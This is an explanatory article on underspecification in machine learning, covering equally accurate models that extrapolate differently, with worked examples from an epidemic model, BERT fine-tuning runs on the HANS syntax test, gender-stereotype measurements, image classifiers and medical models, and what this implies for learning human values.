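# Underspecification in machine learning: why models that fit the same data equally well extrapolate differently, and what this means for learning human values

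## What is underspecification in machine learning?

In machine learning, a training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different models that perform equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. Those models may behave quite differently on new kinds of input. The term in this sense comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), a preprint by forty researchers, later published in revised form as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022). They wanted to explain why systems that score well in development often behave badly in use. The phenomenon is older than the name, and several fields have described something close to it.

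### Training, testing and what the test leaves open

A machine-learning model is a function that turns inputs into outputs, such as a photograph into a label. A developer chooses a family of functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. Since a model can fit its training examples by memorising them, developers keep some examples back and measure accuracy on those, which is called held-out testing. They usually split the examples at random, so both sets come from the same source, or in statistical terms the same distribution. Data from that source are in-distribution, and data from a different source are out-of-distribution. A distribution shift is the change from one source to the other, as when a clinic replaces the camera that took the training images.

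In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task by at least three rules, using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All of these rules give the right answers on held-out pictures from the same source, so testing on those pictures can't show which rule the network had learned. It had learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions.

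Location and shape fit the examples equally well, so the preference for location came from the learner. Whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well is called its inductive bias. The network in the toy case was "fully connected", meaning that every pixel has its own separate connections to the next layer. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have relied on location. With the same pictures and the same test, it would have had to find a different rule.

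Chance also affects which model training produces. Training normally starts from random parameter values and runs through the examples in a random order. The random seed is the number that fixes these choices, so two runs with the same data, code and settings but different seeds can produce different models. Language models often have two seeds that matter: the pretraining seed, for the long first training on general text, and the fine-tuning seed, for the short later training on a particular task. A "pipeline" is the whole procedure that turns training data into a model, including the architecture, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters), the seed and the validation (checks on held-out data).

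### The near-optimal set

A little notation makes the idea exact. Let P be the distribution behind the training data, let X be an input and Y its correct output, and let the loss be a number that measures how bad a model's answer is. The risk of a model f is its average loss over P:

R_P(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) distributed according to P.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate, and a held-out test estimates it. D'Amour and colleagues write F* for the set of models that a pipeline could return with about the same, near-lowest risk. With F for all the models that the pipeline could return, R* for the lowest risk among them, and ε for a small tolerance, this near-optimal set is

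F* = { f in F : R_P(f) ≤ R* + ε }.

A pipeline is underspecified when F* contains many different models.

Two models in F* can give the same answers wherever P puts any probability and different answers elsewhere. Their risks are then identical, because inputs that never occur under P contribute nothing to the average. Training, tuning settings on validation data, and the final test all compare models by this average or an estimate of it, so none of them can distinguish the two models. Collecting more data from the same source doesn't help, since it only estimates the same average more precisely. Which model is chosen must therefore depend on something else in the pipeline. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) lists the random seed, the order of the data, and even the hardware as candidates.

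A pipeline that checks only in-distribution risk picks from F* arbitrarily, in the sense that no step checks the property the user cares about. The pick need not be uniformly random, since an inductive bias may lead almost every run to the same part of F*. But F* may well contain a good model that the pipeline doesn't return. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) describe an "underspecification gap" between the information in a dataset and the information that the desired behaviour requires. Their example is a collection of bird photographs that always have nature in the background. Either the bird or the background is enough to predict the label, so the knowledge that the label refers to the bird has to come from outside the dataset.

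Finding out whether members of F* differ in practice requires a stress test, which evaluates behaviour that in-distribution accuracy does not measure. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) describes how his group trained several versions of a model, usually differing only in their random initial weights, and confirmed that they did about equally well on the ordinary test set. The group then ran every version on inputs such as pixelated images or sentences with the pronouns changed. Scores varied more on these stress tests than on the ordinary test, sometimes by a factor of ten.

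### An epidemic with three futures

The simplest illustration that D'Amour and colleagues give needs no neural network. It uses the SIR model, a textbook description of an epidemic that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Write s and i for the susceptible and infected shares. Then

ds/dt = −β s i

di/dt = β s i − i/D

where β is the transmission rate per day and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. The forecaster has the infection counts of the first weeks and must work out β and D from them.

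In those weeks nearly everyone is still susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the second equation becomes di/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) i. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and we can estimate only this difference from the early counts. If the rate is 0.3 a day, infections double about every 2.3 days, and every pair of values with β = 0.3 + 1/D fits the counts.

The later course depends on a different combination, the basic reproduction number R0 = βD. This is the number of people whom one infected person would infect if everyone else were susceptible. Infections stop rising once βs equals 1/D, that is, once s has fallen to 1/R0. To find the infected share at that moment, divide the second equation by the first, which gives di/ds = −1 + 1/(R0 s), and integrate from the start of the epidemic, where s ≈ 1 and i ≈ 0. The result is i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R0. Setting s = 1/R0 yields the peak:

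peak infected share = 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0.

| β (per day) | D (days) | Early growth, β − 1/D | R0 = βD | Peak infected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 23.3% |
| 0.35 | 20 | 0.3 | 7 | 57.9% |

In a city of a million people, then, the same early counts are compatible with a peak of about 29,000, 233,000, or 579,000 simultaneous infections.

Held-out testing can't distinguish the three pairs. If the forecaster holds out every fifth day of the early record, all three predict the missing days equally well. Waiting a little longer may not help much either. Once 1% of the population has caught the disease, the growth rate has dropped to 0.287 a day if β is 1.3 and D is 1, and to about 0.297 if β is 0.35 and D is 20. Ordinary noise in case counts could easily hide that difference. A program that starts from a random guess and adjusts β and D until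 the curve fits will stop somewhere along β = 0.3 + 1/D, at a point that depends on the initial guess.

The problem is the kind of evidence, and it would arise even if the real epidemic followed these equations perfectly. If doctors observe that patients stay infectious for five days, then β must be 0.5 and R0 must be 2.5, which leaves only one forecast.

### When the best model is itself the problem

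Models also fail under distribution shift when the best in-distribution predictor must use a feature that misleads in deployment. D'Amour and colleagues call this structural failure. Every model in F* has the defect, so the failure doesn't come from ties between models. In their example, doctors sometimes mark a suspicious patch of skin with violet surgical ink before someone photographs it. If the ink appears more often beside melanomas than beside harmless moles, it helps predict the label in that set of images, and a model that ignores it is less accurate on them.

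*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a neural network approved in Europe as a medical device on pictures of 130 skin lesions, 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles, with and without ink. Specificity, the share of harmless moles that the network correctly identified as harmless, fell from 84.1% without ink to 45.8% with it, which means false alarms rose from 17 moles to 58. Cropping the ink out of the pictures raised specificity to 97.2%. The investigators suggest that the network may have learned to associate ink with melanoma because ink was overrepresented in the melanoma training images, though they did not retrain the network to check. D'Amour and colleagues go further and argue that the best predictor for such training data has to use the ink.

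Retraining the same pipeline with different random seeds distinguishes a structural failure from underspecification. If a developer trains ten models this way and the failure is structural, all ten lose specificity when ink appears, because using the ink lowered each model's loss. If the pipeline is underspecified, the ten models do equally well on the held-out set, but their results vary on the stress test. Fixing a structural failure requires changing the data or the objective, because none of the existing candidates is worth selecting. An underspecified pipeline may already be able to produce a good model, and an additional requirement could pick it out.

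Differences between seeds prove that F* contains models that behave differently, but F* may contain such models even when every seed gives the same behavior, because an inductive bias may lead every run to the same rule. Ten star-and-moon networks might all classify by location even though a rule based on shape would score just as well. Changing the seed samples only the part of F* that the pipeline tends to reach, and D'Amour conjectured that the full sets behind many successful applications are much larger than his experiments could show. The two conditions can also occur together. For example, all the models in a family may use the ink, but some may rely on it far more than others.

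### Rashomon sets, predictive multiplicity and shortcuts

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the existence of many different equations with about the same minimum error. The name comes from the Japanese film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of one incident. His first example was a regression limited to five of thirty available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations fit within 1% of the best, each with a different set of supposedly important variables. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. D'Amour writes that he noticed only after finishing his own large study that Breiman had already run a small version of it.

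Statisticians now call the set of near-equally good models a Rashomon set, which is nearly the same thing as F*, but they have studied it for different reasons. Breiman worried about which equation a scientist should believe when many fit the data. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, see the abundance of good models as mostly good news, because a developer can search the set for a simpler or fairer model without losing accuracy. Researchers can now enumerate or represent the whole set for decision trees and generalised linear models, according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). To benefit in this way, developers must be able to examine the set and state what they want from it. With a large neural network, they can't examine the whole set and see only a handful of samples from it.

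Breiman's remedy was to combine many competing models. Several models from the same pipeline form an ensemble, whether they are combined or only compared. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), objected that many different ensembles may also fit the data well, so this remedy may only replace a choice among models with a choice among ensembles. D'Amour adds that averaging contradictory causal models seldom produces the right one. In his group's experiments, an averaged model could do worse on a stress test than the best single model in the ensemble.

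Predictive multiplicity is a narrower notion that concerns individual cases. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define it as occurring when almost equally accurate models give conflicting predictions. They studied data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a conflicting prediction for over 17% of the people. For 44%, the prediction depended on which of the almost equally accurate models was chosen.

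Marx and colleagues also prove a limit on such conflicts. Two yes-or-no classifiers can disagree about a case only if one of them is wrong about it, so the share of cases they disagree on cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that each err on 2% of cases can disagree on at most 4%. This limit does not apply outside the distribution P, because a low error rate on P does not restrict a model's answers elsewhere. The same two models could disagree on every input outside P. Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity concern performance and predictions on in-distribution data. Teney and colleagues' formal definition of underspecification instead depends on how large a set of models can have low training and validation risk and still make distinct out-of-distribution predictions.

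Shortcut learning describes what a model has learned, while underspecification describes the pipeline that produced it. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on in-distribution tests but fails on out-of-distribution ones. One of their examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans by recognising the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and using how common pneumonia was there. It did much worse on scans from new hospitals. A shortcut can arise in either of the ways above. The location rule for stars and moons was one of several equally good options, while the ink rule, if D'Amour and colleagues are right, was necessary for the best score.

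Philosophers of science call the general problem the underdetermination of theory by data, meaning that a body of evidence may support two incompatible theories equally well. The idea is usually associated with Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. According to some very strong versions, no possible evidence could decide between certain rival theories. Underspecification is more modest because it is relative to a pipeline and its data, and another kind of evidence would often decide between the models, as the doctors' observation does in the epidemic example. D'Amour prefers a comparison with causal inference, where many causal models may be compatible with the same observed distribution, but he calls even that analogy inexact.

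### Why the question arises for human values

Geirhos and colleagues remark that people turn to learning from examples because the intended solution to a complex problem is mostly impossible to write down. Developers cannot write out what people want from an AI system, for example, so they ask people to compare outputs and train a reward model, which scores outputs by how much people would prefer them. Testing the reward model on held-back comparisons checks whether it agrees with people on the kinds of outputs they have already judged. It does not check the value extrapolation, meaning the judgments that a learned model of human values gives about options unlike any on which anyone collected feedback. If the pipeline is underspecified, several reward models could match human raters equally often and still rank the unfamiliar options differently. In the epidemic example, later case counts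 will eventually show which forecast was right, but people may have no settled view about a sufficiently strange option, and then there is nothing to check the extrapolation against.

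## How differently do equally accurate BERT models handle syntax?

Syntax is convenient for checking whether equally accurate models extrapolate differently, because every test item has a known answer. People rarely disagree about who did what in a simple English sentence, whereas they may have no settled view about a very strange option. The best-known experiment of this kind used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Google pretrained it on Wikipedia and a large collection of books by hiding some of the words and training the model to predict them. Other developers then fine-tune it for their own tasks.

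### Inference as a task, HANS as a stress test

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the relation between them. The right label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, "contradiction" if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. The usual training set is MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), which contains about 390,000 labelled pairs. One pair, labelled "contradiction", has the premise "You outwitted me" and the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me".

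A model can label many such pairs correctly without working out the grammar of either sentence. In 2019 McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published HANS, a stress test for three shortcuts that MNLI might teach:

- Lexical overlap: assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would then entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: assume that a premise entails any unbroken string of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
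- Constituent: assume that a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from templates for 30 grammatical constructions. A model that always follows the shortcuts gets 100% on half of the constructions and 0% on the other half. "Contradiction" and "neutral" both count as "non-entailment", so guessing between the two labels yields 50%.

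### One hundred fine-tunings of one model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one released BERT checkpoint (a saved set of parameter values) on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed in the order of the training examples and in the starting values of the classifier, the small final layer that turns BERT's output into one of the three labels. The classifier has roughly 2,300 parameters and the rest of the model about 110 million, so nearly all parameters had the same starting values in every run.

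On MNLI alone, the 100 models looked nearly identical. Their accuracy on 9,815 held-out examples ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and they made largely the same mistakes. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples, although two models that each err on 16% could agree on as few as 68%. All 100 models were right on 6,526 examples and wrong on 526.

The models performed differently on HANS. The table gives the accuracy McCoy and colleagues report for nine of the constructions on which the shortcuts fail. In each case, the correct answer is that the second sentence does not follow from the first.

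| Shortcut | Construction | Example of an invalid inference | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Lexical overlap | Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Lexical overlap | Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 9% | 33% | 67% |
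| Lexical overlap | Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Lexical overlap | Passive | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Subsequence | Prepositional phrase on subject | The managers near the scientist shouted → The scientist shouted | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Constituent | Clause after "unless" and the like | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | 14% | 41% | 70% |
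| Constituent | Clause after a verb such as "said" | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker → The lawyer saw the banker | 2% | 17% | 42% |
| Constituent | Disjunction | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author → The athletes saw the author | 0% | 0% | 3% |

At least one run accepted essentially every subject-object swap as a valid inference, while another rejected two thirds of them, a gap much too wide for sampling noise to explain. The runs that rejected more swaps don't seem to have been simply readier to answer "non-entailment". Every run scored at least 98% on valid pairs with prepositional phrases, such as "The tourists by the actor called the authors", which entails "The tourists called the authors". Even the run that rejected 76% of the invalid inferences with prepositional phrases accepted nearly all of the valid ones.

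However, none of the 100 runs mastered the grammar. Averaged over the five lexical-overlap constructions in which the shortcut fails, the best run scored 55%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and the worst scored 5%. All the models relied on the shortcut, but to very different degrees.

### Where the runs agreed

Scores also varied less across most of HANS than the extreme cases suggest. McCoy and colleagues sort the constructions into six categories, two for each shortcut, according to whether the shortcut works or fails. All the runs scored between 93% and 100% on the three categories where the shortcuts work. When the shortcuts fail, the runs scored between 1% and 14% on the subsequence category and between 3% and 24% on the constituent category. Scores varied widely only in the category where the lexical overlap shortcut fails, although a category average can hide variation,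 as the sentences with "unless" show.

The models misinterpreted passive sentences in nearly every run. At least 96% of the time, they wrongly accepted "The senators helped the managers" as following from "The senators were helped by the managers". They also scored 99% or more on passive examples where the inference was valid, so a test containing only those examples would have missed the problem.

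Nearly every run misreads passives, but structural failure seems an unlikely cause, since it is hard to see how this mistake would help a model on MNLI. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained parameters, and a bias in those parameters could have led them to the same error. The experiment can't distinguish this from a bias in BERT's architecture or in the fine-tuning procedure.

### Why MNLI accuracy leaves the choice open

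Researchers had seen similar divergence before, in artificial tasks. In 2018 Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks to replace symbols in a sequence. All of them exceeded 99% accuracy on ordinary test data, but on one out-of-distribution set their accuracy ranged from close to 0% to over 90%. The same year McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained 100 networks of each of six types on data compatible with two grammatical rules. Networks of some types nearly all adopted the same rule, while networks of other types split between the two. Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 recurrent networks to look up values in tables, and only a few could then combine the lookups in new ways. In all three studies, the researchers deliberately left certain examples out of the training data, whereas nobody designed MNLI to be ambiguous in this way.

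The MNLI training set is still ambiguous, because few of its examples would expose the shortcut. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, counted the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. They found 2,380 among 391,722 pairs, and 2,139 of these are labeled "entailment". A model that used the lexical-overlap shortcut to label all 2,380 "entailment" would be right on 90% of them. Its 241 errors would be 0.06% of the whole set, or about six pairs in a held-out sample of 9,815. The accuracies of the 100 BERT runs differed by 1.2 percentage points, about twenty times as much. A model that follows the shortcut and a model that parses the sentences can therefore both belong to the near-optimal set F*.

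McCoy and colleagues explain the variation in terms of the loss surface, where each point is a setting of the model's parameters and its height is the loss. Training moves downhill until it reaches a local minimum, where every small step leads up. They suggest that the surface for MNLI has many minima that BERT is equally likely to reach, so where a run ends up depends more or less arbitrarily on the initial classifier weights and the order of the examples. They did not examine the surface itself, but their suggestion is consistent with later work, which found that models that use the shortcut and models that avoid it lie in separate basins of the surface.

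They derive two remedies from this account. Developers could use models with stronger inductive biases, which would favour some minima over others, or train on sentences that cover more grammatical phenomena, which would remove some of the bad minima. The composition of the training data does have an effect. When Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on artificial pairs in which complete overlap always went with entailment, its accuracy on the invalid lexical-overlap pairs dropped towards zero. But that experiment made the data worse, so it doesn't establish how many counterexamples would make a model reliable.

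McCoy and colleagues also contrast the BERT models, which learned different rules from identical sentences, with children, who arrive at similar grammars despite hearing very different sentences. They base the claim about children on Noam Chomsky's theoretical work and did not measure how much speakers vary. If the contrast holds, a natural reading is that human learners share an inductive bias strong enough to make up for the differences in what they hear. But a shared bias helps only if it favours the right rule, and the BERT runs agreed with one another about passives while getting them wrong.

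### Changing the pretraining seed as well

All 100 models started from the same pretrained checkpoint, so McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating the pretraining would produce even more variation. D'Amour and colleagues studied the effect of pretraining in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They pretrained the larger, 340-million-parameter version of BERT five times from scratch, changing only the pretraining seed. They then fine-tuned each of the five checkpoints on MNLI with 20 different seeds, for another 100 models.

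Accuracy on MNLI ranged from 83.4% to 84.4% for text of the same genres as the training data, and from 83.8% to 84.7% for other genres. HANS accuracy varied much more and was almost unrelated to MNLI accuracy. The rank correlation between the two was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.27), where 1 means that the models rank in the same order on both tests and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. Picking the model with the best MNLI score would therefore do little to secure a high HANS score.

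The pretraining seed had an effect of its own. D'Amour and colleagues compared the variation between the five checkpoints with the variation among fine-tunings of the same checkpoint, using an F statistic that should be near 1 if the pretraining seed has no effect. It was 4.95 for HANS, 19.6 for a test that adds a meaningless negated phrase to ordinary MNLI pairs, and 25.1 for a test that adds spelling errors. With 20 models per checkpoint, the share of the variance due to the pretraining seed is about (F − 1)/(F + 19), which is roughly a sixth for HANS and about half for the other two tests. These shares are rough because there were only five pretrainings, but they suggest that repeating only the fine-tuning misses some of the variation, and that the amount missed depends on the behaviour being tested.

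D'Amour and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of its accuracy on others. HANS accuracy correlated at between about −0.1 and 0.2 with accuracy on the other tests, which covered antonyms, numerical reasoning, spelling errors and several kinds of irrelevant added text. Correlations were higher between similar tests, such as around 0.4 to 0.5 between two tests that each append a meaningless phrase. A developer therefore could not have relied on one stress test to find generally robust models, and would have had to test separately for each property that mattered.

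Accuracy on MNLI did correlate with accuracy on misspelt sentences, at about 0.4, perhaps because those sentences are MNLI pairs with small changes and so lie close to the training distribution.

### Stereotypes at equal accuracy

Besides differences in grammatical competence, the same method can reveal differences that people would judge morally. To look for these, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned the same five checkpoints on two more tasks, again 20 times each.

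In the first task, a model scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. The 100 models' scores had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings, so by the usual standard the models were almost equally good. The researchers then gave them sentences such as "a doctor is walking", "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". For each profession, they subtracted the profession sentence's similarity to the "man" sentence from its similarity to the "woman" sentence. A model that doesn't associate the profession with either gender should give a difference of about zero. The correlation between these differences and the actual percentage of women in each profession in the United States was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others.

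The second task was to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to, in sentences whose wording makes the answer clear without any knowledge of who usually does which job. All the models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate on the ordinary test set, but the correlation between their answers and employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among systems of different designs, so changing the seed affected this correlation about as much as changing the type of system.

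Accuracy and stereotyping were only weakly related, with rank correlations of 0.21 on sentence similarity and 0.08 on pronouns. A developer could therefore have picked one of the less stereotyped models with little or no loss of accuracy, but only by measuring stereotyping. This would not have removed the problem, because even the lowest correlations with gender were well above zero. Every run depended on gender to some degree, and the seed determined how much more dependence a model acquired.

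The researchers also used principal component analysis to find the main way in which 20 fine-tunings of a single checkpoint disagreed about sentence similarity. The pattern that accounted for the largest share of the variation, 22%, concerned gender at its extremes. Models at one end treated "man" as clashing with "nurse" or "receptionist", and "woman" as clashing with "carpenter" or "doctor", while models at the other end did not.

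Pretrained models differ in how much they favour stereotypes even before fine-tuning. StereoSet is a benchmark that asks a language model to fill a gap in a text with a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical or a nonsensical option. Its overall score is higher when a model avoids nonsense without favouring the stereotype. The scores of the five BERT checkpoints spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap separating the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, even though those six differed in size, design and training data. The checkpoints varied more in how often they chose the stereotype than in how well they avoided nonsense, which is close to what pretraining rewards.

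### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer work confirms that BERT relies on the overlap shortcut. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained the smaller BERT on MNLI and had a language model propose surface patterns that might serve as shortcuts. They then edited sentence pairs to remove a pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. For nine of the ten patterns tested, this made BERT less confident in the label that usually goes with the pattern. The procedure also found the lexical-overlap shortcut without a hint from the researchers.

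Larger models do better on HANS after fine-tuning but still rely on the shortcuts. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. Both reached 92% to 93% on MNLI. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, Llama scored 39% and Qwen 45%, compared with an average of about 15% for the 100 BERT runs. Both scores were below the 50% that guessing would give. The researchers used three seeds but did not report how much HANS accuracy varied between them.

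Many developers now give a general-purpose model written instructions instead of fine-tuning one. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS when prompted with a description of the task. Ten fine-tuned BERT models in the same study averaged 84% and 52%. HANS had been public for years, so GPT-4o may have been trained on some of its sentences, but the improvement is large, and stronger models have appeared since. Prompting alone does not produce this improvement, since Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, scored 52.3% on HANS with worked examples in the prompt (*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, 2026).

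A score of 82% describes one released model. To learn what other models the same pipeline could have produced, OpenAI would have to retrain GPT-4o from a new seed, which outsiders can't do. Even for fine-tuning, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that large models are rarely compared across several seeds because of the expense. Researchers who do repeat the pretraining mostly work with small models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five sizes of an existing family of language models from nine new seeds each. The largest of these had 410 million parameters, not many more than the larger BERT. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that bigger models from different seeds grew more alike late in training, while smaller ones did not. They compared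 the models' next-word probabilities, which can match closely in ordinary text even when the models differ on the rare constructions that HANS tests.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports on fine-tuning a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied more among three fine-tuning seeds than it did with any change of data or method the researchers tried, and this overturned five conclusions they had already written down. All three models wrote their reasoning entirely in Greek, but the share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Unlike the BERT runs, these models were not equally accurate, but they do show that the fine-tuning seed can still strongly affect one aspect of a much larger model's behaviour while hardly affecting another.

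## Do equally accurate medical and vision models also diverge?

The BERT experiments tested one kind of network on one kind of data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same divergence in models of photographs, genetic data, hospital records and medical images. They report some divergence in every case, but the strength of the evidence varies. The evidence for photographs is about as clear as the evidence for sentences, while the evidence for medical images comes from a few models and small groups of patients.

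### The stress-test protocol

In each field, the researchers follow roughly the procedure they used for BERT. They retrain a working pipeline several times with a small change, usually a new random seed, and confirm that the models score about equally well on in-distribution data. They then run stress tests suited to the application.

Some of these tests are stratified, meaning they split an ordinary test set into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and measure accuracy in each group. Shifted tests use data from another source, such as a camera that took none of the training images. Contrastive tests change an input, for example from "a man is walking" to "a woman is walking", and compare the model's outputs before and after.

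A wide spread of stress-test scores does not establish underspecification by itself, so D'Amour and colleagues make three further checks. First, they compare the spread with the spread on the ordinary test or, if the two tests use different scales, with the gap between models of different designs. Second, they check whether ordinary accuracy predicts stress-test scores. If it did, the low scorers might just be worse models, and a smaller tolerance ε would exclude them from the near-optimal set F*. Third, they check whether the differences are systematic, because some models will score higher than others by luck on any finite test, especially a small one.

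### Photographs

ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. D'Amour and colleagues used it to train 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with different seeds. They also fine-tuned BiT ("Big Transfer"), a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, 30 times from the same checkpoint. The BiT runs differed in their seeds and in how the researchers set the starting values for fine-tuning.

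One stress test, ImageNet-C, applies artificial corruptions such as pixelation or blur to the ordinary ImageNet test photographs. The results here use the strongest of its five corruption levels. The other test, ObjectNet, contains new photographs of objects from 113 of the ImageNet categories, in varied settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy on each test and the standard deviation across models, in percentage points.

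| Test | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 models varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on clean ones. With 50,000 test photographs, random errors would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points at that accuracy, so a spread of 2.4 points must reflect real differences between the models. The effect depends strongly on the type of corruption. The models' accuracy differed very little when the brightness was changed, while the BiT models differed most when the contrast was changed.

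Ordinary accuracy did not clearly predict accuracy on any of the corrupted sets, since every 95% confidence interval for the correlation included zero. But fifty models are too few to rule out a modest correlation, because a sample of that size can detect only correlations of about 0.28 or more with any reliability. A sample of 30 can detect only those above about 0.36.

The differences on ObjectNet were smaller but still systematic. D'Amour and colleagues compared the spread in accuracy with the spread they would expect if the same errors fell at random among the models. The observed spread was larger than nearly all the random ones, with p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and p below 0.001 for BiT. On the ordinary test, the p-values were 0.20 and 0.47, so the spread there was consistent with chance. For BiT models, however, accuracy on the ordinary test partly predicted accuracy on ObjectNet, with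 a rank correlation of 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.71).

The researchers also counted how often two models classified the same photograph differently. This rate rose from 16% on ImageNet to 51% on ObjectNet for ResNet-50, and from 6% to 25% for BiT. Most of the increase comes from lower accuracy, because models that make more errors have more chances to disagree. Disagreement divided by the error rate rose only from 0.66 to 0.69 for ResNet-50 and from 0.46 to 0.53 for BiT. The comparison with randomly distributed errors is therefore better evidence of divergence than raw disagreement.

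### Genetic risk scores

A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from a person's genetic variants, usually by taking a weighted sum of them. Many variants are so closely correlated that it is hard to tell from the data which of them affects the trait. Developers therefore group correlated variants into clusters and include one variant from each cluster in the score.

D'Amour and colleagues used data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to build 1,000 scores for intraocular pressure (the fluid pressure inside the eye), each with a different selection of representatives. All the scores had similar errors on held-out participants from the mostly British training population, but their errors varied far more on participants whom the researchers classified as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was positive but, at 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.070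 to 0.20), too weak to help anyone choose a score that will transfer well.

A likely explanation is that some representatives predict eye pressure only because they usually occur with the variant that affects it. How often the two variants occur together can differ between populations, so these representatives may predict less well in some of them.

One of the 1,000 scores used the standard selection rule from PLINK, a popular genetics program. It did slightly better than the scores based on random selections for British participants, but no better for the other participants. That rule produces the same score every time, so the researchers saw the variation only because they deliberately sampled F*.

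### Kidney injury and the hospital clock

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that often affects hospital patients. In 2019, Tomašev and colleagues developed a recurrent neural network, which processes records in time order, to predict the condition up to 48 hours ahead from electronic health records. The network predicted 55.8% of all episodes and 90.2% of those that led to dialysis.

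Such records reflect both the patient's body and how the hospital works. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Hospitals measure it in most patients each morning as part of a broad set of tests, but patients who need close monitoring often have extra, smaller sets of tests at other hours. A model can therefore learn to treat a test at an unusual hour as a sign of concern. This improves its predictions as long as the hospital keeps its routine, but may cause errors where the routine is different.

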